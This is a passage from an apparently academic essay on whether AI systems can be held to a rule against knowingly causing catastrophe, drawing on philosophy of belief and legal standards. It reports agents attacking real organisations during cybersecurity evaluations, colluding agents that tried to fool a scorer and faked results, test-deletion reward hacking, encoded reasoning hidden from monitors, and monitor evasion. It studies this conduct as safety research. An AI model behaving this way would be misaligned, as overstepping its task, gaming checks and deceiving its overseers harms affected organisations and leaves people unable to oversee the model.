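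In their own experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They used ordinary instructions of the form "You are a helpful assistant" followed by a name and a developer. If Gemini then said it was Qwen, this looked like a simple lie, since it normally says it is Gemini. To see whether it was only playing along, they told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked it to describe itself.

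After a MASK scenario, this request almost always made Gemini drop its character and give its real identity. After the Qwen instructions, it usually kept saying it was Qwen. It stopped only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those used to get around safety training. Smith and colleagues concluded that the instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself, and that its false statements were therefore honest mistakes.

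The researchers considered whether Gemini was merely following its instructions. They rejected this because Gemini dropped the role when asked if it had been told "Pretend you are Qwen" or given an obviously fictional character. The plausibility of the instructions also seemed to matter. All four models tested found the Qwen instructions far more plausible than the MASK scenarios, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was much more doubtful than the others.

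This is decent evidence that Gemini wasn't playing Qwen as a fictional role, but weaker evidence that it believed it was Qwen. Companies often sell another firm's model under their own brand name, and a model may learn to keep to a brand name more firmly than to a role in a story. If Gemini was doing this, asking it to stop roleplaying would have no effect, because it wasn't roleplaying. The tests also covered only what Gemini said. On Schwitzgebel's view, Gemini fitted the part of the profile that concerns speech, but we would also need to know what it inferred and did. For example, researchers could give it a task that requires looking up its own technical limits, and see whose documentation it opens.

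### Agents that act through tools

Many language models can now run programs, send messages and change files, so agents built on them can act in ways that contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues consider such contradictions the most convincing kind of evidence for deceptive intent. If Gemini said that it was Qwen but opened Google's documentation to check its own limits, we would have a reason to trust its action over its statement. Because actions take time and effort, they may also reveal what an agent is trying to achieve.

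But a realistic task also allows more explanations of what an agent did. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test from a program and reports that all the tests pass. It may be trying to mislead the programmer, it may have learned that runs without failures earn rewards, or it may have misread the task as an instruction to remove outdated tests. Smith and colleagues warn that labelling apparent deception can be at least as hard in realistic settings as in artificial ones.

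### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and investigators can often read it. Smith and colleagues say that a case is generally easy to label when the model writes that it intends to deceive someone. Current models also struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. If the reservoir network had written "this will flood the town, but the engineer mustn't find out", few people would need a probe to conclude that it knew about the flood.

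A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it contains nothing incriminating. It doesn't always match what produced the answer, and a model could deceive someone without writing about it. If researchers label a case deceptive only when the written reasoning mentions the deception, they will label every deception the model didn't write about as honest. They might then approve a detector that only recognises talk about deception. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deceptions they know of involved written reasoning, but that researchers might have missed any that didn't.

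Written reasoning could also become less reliable evidence. Models are becoming able to work out more before they write their first word. They might learn to write in a code that a human reader would take for ordinary text, or designers might let them reason in numbers that are never turned into words. Smith and colleagues therefore accept labels based on written reasoning for current models but doubt that such labels will work in the long term.

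Even sincere reasoning shows only what a model concluded at one moment. A person may sincerely conclude that the races are equal every time she thinks about it, and still act as if they were not. A line in a transcript is one item in the profile of a belief, and it counts for more if the model's later steps depend on it.

Researchers also use a model's written reasoning to check whether it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, after further training, models more often mentioned that they were being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

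Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If the reservoir network opened the gate in what it knew was a simulation, it didn't believe that it was flooding a real town. If it kept the gate shut, it may have done so only because it knew someone was watching. An agent can also mistake real systems for part of a test.

### What Claude took to be real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents whose words and actions pointed to different beliefs. A Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had gained access to the systems of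 three real organisations.

Anthropic's account of what the models took to be real relies mainly on their written reasoning:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The systems were real; in two runs, it added that the real company must be part of the exercise | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | If this was the real internet, its plan would be a real attack; it then decided that it was in a simulation | Carried on |
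| An internal research model (one run) | The systems were simulated; later, that its target was real | Stopped |

The research model is the easiest to interpret. It attacked while it thought the target was simulated and stopped when it found evidence that the target was unrelated to the exercise. Its words and actions changed together, as we would expect if a belief about the target guided both.

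Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, which were genuine. It also took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, and 15 real systems ran its harmful software. From then on it behaved like something that believed it was in a simulation. But that conclusion also let it finish its task, and the transcript can't show whether it would have accepted such weak evidence for an inconvenient conclusion. Anthropic could test this by showing the model the same date and connections in a task it could complete only on real systems.

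Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret, because it wrote that the systems were real and still carried on. It may have believed that the company had agreed to take part, or it may not have cared. Anthropic says that in the runs where a model recognised a system as real and continued, the model assumed that this was part of the challenge. But Anthropic describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Indifference would explain the published facts about the other two equally well.

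### What OpenAI's agents knew

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about a much larger incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

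To pass the test, each agent had to submit a secret string of characters, and the agents had found a way to work out the string without doing the task. It is unusually clear that they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the string improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the string and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Their reasoning, messages and efforts all fit this false belief, and it is hard to think of plausible desires that would explain so much effort without it.

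METR also found that agents often wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and it found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Opus 4.7 could at least sometimes cite the possibility that a real company had been included in the exercise, but these agents had concluded that the attack wasn't allowed.

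An agent can know that an action is outside its task without knowing that it affects real people, since the action might take place in a simulation. Two of the agents apparently took the systems and people to be real. One described something it had found as evidence of a "massive real HF security breach", and another worried about emailing a "real researcher". But a few remarks can't establish what 700 agents believed.

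The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, to read most of them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The finding that agents knew they were doing something unintended came from automated searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents also faked results in at least 96 transcripts, mostly as small experiments. However, the agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning, and one supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. If they didn't expect the scorer to look at their reasoning, they had less motive to write it for show.

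METR could read what the agents had written but had little opportunity to test what they would have done in other circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of them, so the investigators couldn't run it again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something worse under different conditions, which was outside the scope of this one. Dennett and Schwitzgebel hold that having a belief is partly a matter of what the agent would do in other conditions. The investigators could have learned more about what the agents believed by telling some of them that Hugging Face's systems were real and others that they were simulated, and comparing how many in each group joined in.

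## Whether indeterminacy makes the standard ill-defined or only vague

With more tests, METR could have answered some of its questions about what OpenAI's agents knew. A sceptic about the never-knowingly-catastrophic standard thinks that such questions often have no answer, however many tests anyone runs, and that this makes the standard useless. Her argument has three premises:

1. The standard applies only where there is a fact about whether the system knew.
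2. Knowing something requires believing it.
3. For neural networks, rival interpretations are equally good and nothing settles between them.

She concludes that the standard has no definite application to neural networks. It would be like a rule against opening the floodgate on unlucky days, which no release of water would clearly break, however long people argued about it.

### A rule can be vague and still apply

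How strong the first premise must be depends on the third. If rival interpretations tie on every question about what a network knows, the sceptic only needs to say that the standard gives no verdict on a release when no fact settles whether the network knew. That is hard to dispute. But if they tie on only some questions, she has to say that a few missing answers make the standard ill-defined even in cases that do have an answer.

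Ordinary rules don't meet that demand. Drivers must use headlights at night, though there is no exact moment when dusk becomes night. Leaving them off still clearly breaks the rule at midnight and clearly doesn't at noon. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between, and their theories have different consequences for the standard.

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. For example, a network could count as "knowing" that a flood is coming if it is right and at least 80% confident, or at least 90%, or at least 99%. A sentence is true if it is true under all of these definitions, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. So if a flood is coming, a network that is 99.9% confident of it knows, one that is 10% confident doesn't, and there is no fact about whether one that is 85% confident knows.

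One of Dennett's examples shows how a claim can be true on every sharpening. He defines the centre of population of the United States as the point with equal numbers of inhabitants to its north and south, and equal numbers to its east and west. To make this exact, he has to settle trivial matters, such as whether astronauts in orbit count and which part of the body marks a person's position (he picks the navel). He doesn't know where the point is, but he is quite sure that it lies west of where it was ten years earlier, and he would presumably have been just as sure if he had picked a different body part.

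The same method works for interpretations of a network. We can count it as true that a network knew if this is true on every admissible interpretation and every reasonable sharpening of "know". One odd consequence is that a network can definitely break a rule against ever knowingly causing a catastrophe, even if there is no particular occasion on which it definitely broke the rule. Suppose the network floods the town on Monday and again on Tuesday, and there are only two admissible interpretations. On one, it knew on Monday but not on Tuesday, and on the other, it knew on Tuesday but not on Monday. Then it isn't definitely true of either day that the network knowingly flooded the town. But it did so at least once on both interpretations, so it has definitely broken the rule. Critics of supervaluationism dislike this kind of result, but it helps the operators, who can retire the network without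 deciding between the interpretations.

Epistemicists think that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Timothy Williamson, the knowledge-first philosopher, is the view's best-known defender. A network might know something at 87.3% confidence and not at 87.2%, with the boundary depending on how people use the word "know" in ways too complicated to trace. The standard would then be well-defined, and every release would either break it or not. Engineers would still have to stay well clear of the boundary because they couldn't locate it. An epistemicist could also say that one of two tied interpretations is right and we can never find out which, but Dennett and Bennett both reject hidden right answers of that kind.

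On degree theories, truth itself comes in degrees. It might be 0.1 true that the network knew about a particular flood, which is different from saying that the network was 10% confident of it. Imagine 20 releases like this. It is 0.9 true of each that the network didn't knowingly flood the town. On the usual rule, a string of claims joined by "and" is as true as its least true member, so it is still 0.9 true that the network complied throughout. Dorothy Edgington developed an alternative on which degrees of truth combine as probabilities do. If the 20 releases are unrelated, the figure falls to

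$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

Degree theorists disagree about whether many slight violations add up to a serious one. The disagreement matters for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, but not for a release where the network plainly knew.

None of these theories makes the clear cases unclear. If the sceptic grants that some cases are clear, she can't use the unclear ones to show that the standard never applies.

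### Knowing without believing

The second premise is the standard view, but some philosophers reject it. Colin Radford described a man who insists that he has never learned any English history. When pressed for the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he says 1603 and thinks he is guessing, but he learned the date at school and has forgotten learning it. Radford thought the man knew the date without believing it. If he is right, a tie between interpretations over what a network believes might not be a tie over what it knows.

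Some AI researchers already measure knowledge without mentioning belief. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's knowledge of the answer to a question as the fraction of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the model ranks the correct answer higher. If we asked the reservoir network which street would flood first, and it ranked the right street above three of four wrong ones, its knowledge would be 0.75, so knowledge on this definition is a matter of degree.

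The definition still requires interpretation. Gekhman and colleagues distinguish external knowledge, which they score from the model's observable outputs, from internal knowledge, which they score from its inner workings. A network could do badly on one and well on the other, so anyone applying the standard would have to decide which counts. Rankings also leave out confidence. The question "Will the town flood?", with one wording for each answer, gives only one pair of answers to rank, so the score is either 0 or 1. A network that leaned slightly towards "yes" would get the same score as one that was certain.

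Rejecting the second premise is therefore a poor way to save the standard. People want to ban knowingly causing a catastrophe because a system that expects a disaster and goes ahead is especially dangerous. Radford's man didn't expect 1603 to be right. A network in his position would have the information that a flood was coming without expecting the flood, and its operators would have to fix a different problem from the one the ban is meant to address.

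### Four releases and three interpretations

For the third premise, the sceptic needs indeterminacy to be wholesale, meaning that whatever we ask about, the network knew it under one admissible interpretation and didn't know it under another. Indeterminacy is local if admissible interpretations differ about some of the things a network may know and match on others.

Imagine that the reservoir network floods the town four times in a year, each time when the gate could safely have stayed shut. Investigators have found a pattern of activations that usually goes with floods, and they have ruled out all but three interpretations:

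- **Flood:** the pattern means that the town will flood.
- **River:** the pattern means only that the river will be high. The network foresaw a flood only if it also worked out that the river would top the flood wall.
- **Strict:** the same as River, except that the network believed what it had worked out only if it could use it for several purposes, such as choosing when to open the gate and giving orders.

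Did the network know that each release would flood the town?

| Release | What happened | Flood | River | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The pattern appeared. The network worked out that the river would top the wall, timed the release accordingly and told the crew which streets to avoid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May | The river was low and the pattern was absent. A blocked drain that no sensor had reported caused the flood | No | No | No |
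| August | The pattern appeared. The network worked out that the river would top the wall, but could use this only to time the release | Yes | Yes | No |
| October | The pattern appeared, but the network never compared the river with the wall | Yes | No | No |

The network broke the standard in March but not in May. For August and October, there may be no fact about whether it did. That indeterminacy is local, and it supports the sceptic on at most half the cases in this table. To make March doubtful as well, she needs an admissible interpretation on which the network didn't expect certain streets to flood, even though it told the crew to avoid them and correctly worked out that water would cover them. Someone could invent one, but it would need as many excuses as the story in which a person mistakes bullets for chocolates, Dennett's example of an interpretation that we can show to be wrong.

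The theorems about rival explanations don't establish wholesale indeterminacy either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of any goal, given a suitable planner. Sutter and colleagues showed that a network can be matched to any algorithm that solves its task, given a suitable reversible map. But these results count every explanation that fits, including many that no sensible interpreter would accept.

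Readings A and B of the network are a more serious threat, because nothing about them is absurd. Reading A has the network start out 95% confident that the ground is wet, and so that a release will flood the town, while Reading B starts it at 5%. If new evidence is $r$ times as likely on wet ground as on dry, the network's odds on wet ground become

$$\text{Reading A: } 19r \qquad\qquad \text{Reading B: } \frac{r}{19}$$

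Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If that is enough for knowledge, the network knows on Reading A when $r$ is at least 1, and on Reading B when $r$ is at least 361. The two readings therefore disagree only when $r$ is at least 1 but less than 361. Three independent signals, each eight times as likely on wet ground, together give $r = 512$, so the network knew even on Reading B.

The sceptic can reply with another reading, on which the network started at one in a billion, so that 512 makes hardly any difference. If the network's choices are the only evidence that counts, this reading is admissible, the indeterminacy is wholesale, and we should accept the sceptic's conclusion. But if an interpretation must also respect what the network had reason to think, as Lewis required, a starting point of one in a billion for wet ground in a rainy valley is inadmissible. The third premise therefore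 depends on which constraints a good interpretation has to meet. Most representationalists and some interpretationists count the network's evidence and internal states as well as its choices, so they have no reason to expect anything worse than local indeterminacy.

Bennett gives another reason to expect clear cases at the bottom of the scale. He thinks we are justified in attributing beliefs to a thing to the extent that doing so unites behaviour that would otherwise look like a jumble. This justification comes in degrees, but he notes that some things can still fail to qualify at all, and he counts thermostats among them. The same is true of a float that opens a gate at a fixed height, so even if it floods the town every spring, it complies with the standard on every admissible interpretation.

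Why, then, do questions about belief seem to demand a yes or a no? Dennett suspects that words create much of the definiteness. He illustrates this with a picture of black bars whose edges fade gradually into white. A simple program picks three dots in a vertical line, lets them vote, and makes all three the majority colour. Where dots are black independently with probability $p$, a vote makes them black with probability

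$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

After one vote, a region that was 70% black becomes about 78% black, and one that was 30% black becomes about 22% black. After many votes, the bars seem to have hard edges, though nothing in the original picture did. Dennett thinks speech does something similar to whatever is going on in a person's head. If he is right, the network could answer "yes" when asked whether it had foreseen October's flood, and we could infer little from how definite the answer was.

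### What the sceptic can still say

Even indeterminacy limited to a few cases could be a serious problem for the standard, because those cases may include nearly all the catastrophes. Dennett thought that two good interpretations of Ella could disagree about her suicide. Interpretations of a network could disagree about catastrophes in the same way, since they rest mostly on evidence of its ordinary behavior.

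Readings A and B support the sceptic. On both, the network keeps the gate shut once the evidence is more than about 1.58 times as likely on wet ground, but it doesn't count as knowing that the ground is wet on both readings until that figure reaches 361. So whenever the network opens the gate, there is at most one reading on which it knew the town would flood, and it never clearly breaks the standard, no matter how many times it floods the town.

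By contrast, a network that gained something from a release even on wet ground would open the gate whatever the evidence, and past 361 it would count as knowing on both readings. The standard therefore catches systems that go ahead despite overwhelming evidence, but gives unclear verdicts on systems that gamble when the evidence is weak. That is a real limit, though the standard was mainly meant for the first kind of system. Deliberate harm also tends to leave more behaviour to interpret. A network trying to flood the town might have to choose the right night, silence an alarm and mislead the engineer, and each step would make it harder to maintain that it expected no flood.

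Training can also increase the share of cases that are unclear, because developers who penalise clear violations will remove a larger proportion of those than of the unclear ones. Suppose a network would knowingly flood the town in 900 simulations and would arguably do so in another 100. Training that eliminates 99% of the clear cases and 10% of the unclear ones leaves 9 clear and 90 unclear. The share of unclear cases has risen from 10% to 91%, without anyone or anything trying to exploit the wording.

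The training in that example helped a lot, cutting the floods from 1,000 to 99. It would have helped much less if the network had learned to keep flooding the town in ways that were harder to classify. For instance, a penalty might teach it to stop comparing the river with the wall before opening the gate. A release that used to look like August's would then look like October's, but the town would flood just as badly. The model that summarised loan applications got past its monitor in much the same way.

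The sceptic can also question what makes a case clear. March was clear because all three admissible interpretations gave the same answer, but "admissible" is vague too, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. A fourth interpretation, on which the network's warning to the crew was a reflex, may be barely good enough to admit. If so, March is a clear case only if we leave that interpretation out, and there is no exact point at which we should stop admitting interpretations.

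Even if it is sometimes indeterminate what a network knows, there may still be clear cases. No sharp line separates the times that are clearly night from those that are only arguably night, but midnight is still night. People have enough experience with night to agree about midnight without agreeing on a theory of it. They don't yet agree on whether a network's internal states count in deciding what it knows, how complex a probe may be, or which other networks to compare it with. Disputes about these criteria could therefore put many more apparently clear cases in doubt than disputes about dusk do. Research might reduce this problem by showing which criteria give stable answers across many networks.

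### How courts use a vague mental element

Criminal courts have to decide what people knew, and they do so without first settling on a theory of belief. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Someone knowingly causes a result if he realises that what he is doing is "practically certain" to bring it about, a standard the code doesn't define as a percentage.

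It treats the circumstances of an act differently from its results. For a circumstance, the person only has to be aware that it exists. New Jersey's version, quoted in *State v. Martin*, also counts someone as knowing about a circumstance if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, but still requires practical certainty for results. Suppose a dam operator is 80% sure that the ground is saturated, and a release onto saturated ground is bound to flood the town. A court might well find that she acted knowingly if the offence were releasing water onto saturated ground, but probably not if it were flooding a town. She is equally confident of both, so how a rule describes the harm can affect whether someone caused it knowingly.

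The high-probability test helps courts deal with wilful blindness, where someone avoids confirming what he strongly suspects. The usual example is a traveller who carries a stranger's suitcase of drugs through customs and takes care not to open it. The Model Penal Code allows a court to find that he knew about the drugs if he was aware of a high probability that they were there, unless he actually believed that they weren't. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court also required that the person take deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

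Courts manage with such vague terms partly because they never have to draw the whole boundary. A jury decides only whether a particular operator knew about a particular flood. If it can't tell, it must acquit, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. That rule exists mainly for gaps in the evidence, but it works just as well where there is no fact to find. The exact line may also matter less than it seems, because a prosecutor who can't prove knowledge can often prove recklessness.

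Jurors can also rely on how alike people are. They know roughly what an ordinary person standing on a dam would notice and conclude, and whether she would mind drowning her neighbours. Because they know roughly what she wants, they can infer a good deal about her beliefs from her actions. Nobody can make the same assumptions about a network's desires, so an investigator who asked what she herself would have known in its place could be badly mistaken.

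Wilful blindness is especially hard to apply to networks. In October the network never compared the river with the wall. If it had avoided the comparison so as not to learn the answer, we could treat it like the traveller. But to show that it did, we would need a further claim about its beliefs and desires, and claims of that kind were already in dispute. Training could have removed the comparison without the network suspecting anything.

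The benefit of the doubt is also harder to justify for networks. Courts give it to defendants because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. Unless networks have interests of their own, shutting down one that didn't know wastes only time and money, whereas clearing one that did know could lead to the destruction of a town. Unlike a court's verdict on a person, verdicts about a network can also be used to retrain it. If developers train on thousands of them, the network can learn to exploit any consistent mistake.

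Investigators of networks have a large advantage over juries because they can replay the afternoon with one gauge changed, or alter an activation and see whether the gate still opens. Such experiments help greatly when the answer is merely hard to find, but they cannot decide between two interpretations that imply the same result for every experiment.

### A goal, a test and a theorem

How much indeterminacy the standard can tolerate depends on how it is used. As a research goal, it needs only enough clear cases to show that current methods fail. Christiano and colleagues work this way on getting models to report what they know. One researcher proposes a training method, and another looks for a situation in which the trained model would give a bad answer despite knowing better. They say they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until the problem is solved. Until then,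 they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

Christiano and colleagues list some signs that together suggest a model knew its answer was worse than another. The first signs are that the question is unambiguously about something in the world with observable effects, that the two answers are very different, and that the model understands how people talk about the subject. Another is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the truth, and that the model did better in training because of this. The last is that, on the occasion in question, this feature helped the model produce an output that suited the facts much better than it would have suited the alternative. The network's conduct in March shows most of these signs, since directing the crew away from particular streets made sense only if those streets were going to flood. They don't claim that the signs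 are necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model could show all of them and still not know.

Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside. In one, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues would prefer "yes", because something real was spreading among the guests, but they wouldn't count "no" as a failure of the method. They contrast this with a case in which someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one. If a model knew about the swap but said the chair looked the same because nothing had happened to it, the model would be unambiguously wrong. They say every method proposed so far fails in cases this clear, and that researchers will have made significant progress by the time it is even debatable whether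 the AI really knew.

This is a sensible way to do research, and local indeterminacy doesn't undermine it. They also argue that handling only the clear cases might be enough for safety, because if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI needn't answer correctly in such cases. This argument helps the standard less than it seems to, because it covers only cases where the catastrophe is unclear. In August and October the catastrophe was clear, but what the network knew was unclear.

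Someone who uses the standard as a test needs more, because she can't choose her cases. An inspector deciding whether the network may go back into service must say something about August and October. She could choose among three verdicts (broke the standard, complied, unclear), but then somebody has to decide what happens to a network when the verdict is unclear. Different inspectors should also reach the same verdict on the same records, and they won't if only some of them admit the Strict interpretation. So the test needs an agreed list of constraints on interpretation, even if the list is partly conventional. A test that has to stop the gate from opening must also produce a result within seconds, which leaves no time for replays.

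Proving that a network meets the standard is the most demanding use. The Alignment Research Center treats a red team, whose job is to find inputs that make a model fail, as a process $D$ that produces inputs. It writes the chance that an input leads to catastrophe as

$$\mathbb{P}_D\big(C(M(x))\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is what the model does with input $x$, and $C$ says whether that is catastrophic. To prove something about knowing catastrophes, we would need a version of $C$ that also looked inside the model and gave a yes or a no for every input that $D$ could produce. Dusk can't stay vague here.

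If the list of admissible interpretations is fixed, the chance that the network knowingly causes a catastrophe is at least the chance that it does so under every interpretation, and at most the chance that it does so under at least one. If it does so under all of them on 2 afternoons in a million, and under at least one on 32, the chance is between 2 and 32 in a million. A proof that the upper figure is zero would show that the network meets the standard whichever interpretation is right. Local indeterminacy therefore makes the proof harder but not impossible. Higher-order vagueness is a bigger problem, because every interpretation added to the list can raise the upper figure.

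In *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues argue for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such guarantees rest partly on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it. We could use that model to work out whether opening the gate floods the town. To cover the word "knowingly", someone would also have to describe the system's beliefs mathematically, for example as the output of a particular probe. The proof would then show that the probe never reads above 95% when the network opens the gate and the town floods. That would rule out the network knowingly flooding the town only if the probe measures what the network believes.

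## Ways to restate the standard so that it can be applied

An inspector ruling on the August and October releases could reword the standard so that she doesn't have to settle what the network knew. The table below gives five possible endings for a rule that begins "The system must never take a catastrophic action". The last column lists which of the four releases break each version.

| Rule | Wording | Releases that break it |
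|---|---|---|
| Any-interpretation | "if, on at least one admissible interpretation, it knows that the action will be catastrophic" | March, August, October |
| All-interpretations | "if, on every admissible interpretation, it knows that the action will be catastrophic" | March |
| Counterfactual | "that it would not take if the action were harmless, or would still take if it had clear evidence of the harm" | Depends on how the network behaves in replays |
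| Probe | "while a named probe on its activations puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% or more" | March, August, October |
| Predictor | "if a named outside predictor, given the same information, would put the chance of catastrophe at 95% or more" | March, August, October |

The table assumes that the probe reads at least 95% whenever the flood pattern appears, and that the predictor knows how high the flood wall is.

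### Counting interpretations

The any-interpretation and all-interpretations rules keep the word "knows" and specify what to do when admissible interpretations disagree. On the original afternoon, the network moved the trucks and then told the engineer that the release was safe. Suppose the investigators still have two admissible interpretations, one on which the network lied to her and another on which moving the trucks was just a routine. The release then breaks the any-interpretation rule but not the all-interpretations rule.

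How much the any-interpretation rule forbids depends on which interpretations are admissible. If the network's choices are the only constraint, we can convert Reading A into a reading on which the network was 99.9% sure of wet ground, just as we converted it into Reading B. Causing any flood the network hadn't completely ruled out would then break the rule, so a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe would become nearly a ban on causing one.

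Even a short list of interpretations can leave a system with no permitted action. Suppose that on one interpretation the network believes that opening the gate will flood the town, and on another it believes that keeping the gate shut will burst the dam. On each interpretation, it has an option it believes is safe. But an operator who applies the any-interpretation rule in advance has to forbid both opening the gate and keeping it shut.

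The all-interpretations rule makes the opposite mistake by clearing the August and October cases. Clearing the August case is the worse mistake, because the network had worked out that the river would top the wall and used this to time the release.

Under the all-interpretations rule, adding an interpretation to the list can clear a release but never condemn one, so a developer whose network is under inspection would want a long list. The any-interpretation rule has the opposite effect, so the developer would want a short one. That is a good reason to agree on the list before anyone knows which releases it will affect.

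### Asking what the network would have done

The counterfactual rule relies on two questions that investigators can try to answer by replaying the afternoon. The harmless question is whether the network would still have opened the gate if the release couldn't have flooded the town. The evidence question is whether it would still have opened the gate if it had received clear evidence that the town would flood.

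The harmless question resembles some formal definitions of intention. According to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), someone who does something intends an outcome, roughly, if he wouldn't have done it had it not affected whether the outcome occurred. In one example, Louis wants to kill Rufus to get an inheritance, so he plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it couldn't have hurt Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

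*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

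A network could be like Bob, who knows about the car but doesn't care. Suppose the network values the power generated by the release at 5 units and places no value on the town. It is 99% sure that the town will flood, but opening the gate is worth 5 units to it either way. It would therefore also have opened the gate if the release had been harmless, so a rule that relied only on the harmless question would clear it.

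Both definitions take the agent's beliefs as given. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the probabilities the agent assigns and the value it places on each outcome, and Ward and colleagues start from the agent's model of what causes what. We know that Bob expected to destroy the car because this is stated in the example, and we couldn't have worked it out from the definition.

The evidence question catches a network like Bob, because it opens the gate even after receiving clear evidence of a flood. But the two questions together still don't separate networks that know from networks that don't:

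| Network | Opens the gate if the release is harmless? | Opens it given clear evidence of a flood? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flood and gains nothing else | No | Yes |
| Expects the flood and doesn't care | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't expect the flood and wouldn't care | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't expect the flood and would care | Yes | No |
| Is 95% sure of the flood and gambles, as on Reading A | Yes | No |

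A network breaks the rule even if it didn't expect the flood, as long as it would have gone ahead anyway. The network's operators may not mind this mistake, since the network would have flooded the town knowingly if it had been better informed. A simple float also breaks the rule, because it can't receive evidence and so can't respond to it. The rule therefore needs an exception for systems that can't use the evidence. The worst mistake is that the gambler passes, even though it was almost certain that the town would flood.

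To apply the rule to the four releases, investigators could replay each one and give the network a reliable forecast of which streets would flood. If it opened the gate every time, all four releases would break the rule, including the one in May, when it had no sign of the blocked drain. If it opened the gate only in the March replay, where it already had that information, only the March release would break the rule.

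### A definition of belief that looks only at behaviour

In 2023, Ward and three colleagues used similar counterfactuals to define belief itself. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, an agent believes a claim if it meets two conditions:

1. It acts as though it had observed that the claim was true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

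They illustrate this with a war game. One player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and the other wants to attack only a weak opponent. The first player defends its position whether it is strong or weak, and the second attacks only if it sees a retreat. So when the first player is weak, the second holds back, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. By the definition, the second player falsely believes that its opponent is strong.

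The second player is only 90% confident of this. Given the game's payoffs, it would also hold back at 60% confidence, and would still count as believing the same thing. How confident an agent has to be to count as believing something therefore depends on what is at stake for it.

In the reservoir case on Reading A, the network was 95% sure that the ground was wet. But it opened the gate, as it would have done if it had observed dry ground, and it would have kept the gate shut if it had observed wet ground. So this definition has the strange result that the network believed the ground was dry. The result is the same on Reading B, so the definition removes the tie between the readings, but only by leaving out the network's confidence, which is where they differ.

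A network like Bob opens the gate whatever it observes about the flood, so that decision doesn't count as showing any belief about the flood. Its orders to the crew may show one. If it moved the trucks off the flood plain but would have left them there after observing that no flood was coming, it believed a flood was coming when it moved them. Investigators should therefore vary the evidence and look at everything the network does.

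Under a related definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The deceiver doesn't have to believe the claim is false, so the network could have deceived the engineer about the release without having any belief about whether the release was safe.

An advantage of a behavioural definition is that a program can check it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every possible situation in a small game and reports whether a strategy is deceptive. They used it during training to reject deceptive strategies, and in both games they tried, the trained agent ended up with the best honest strategy. They caution that checking every situation might be impractical in larger and more realistic problems.

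### When the question changes the answer

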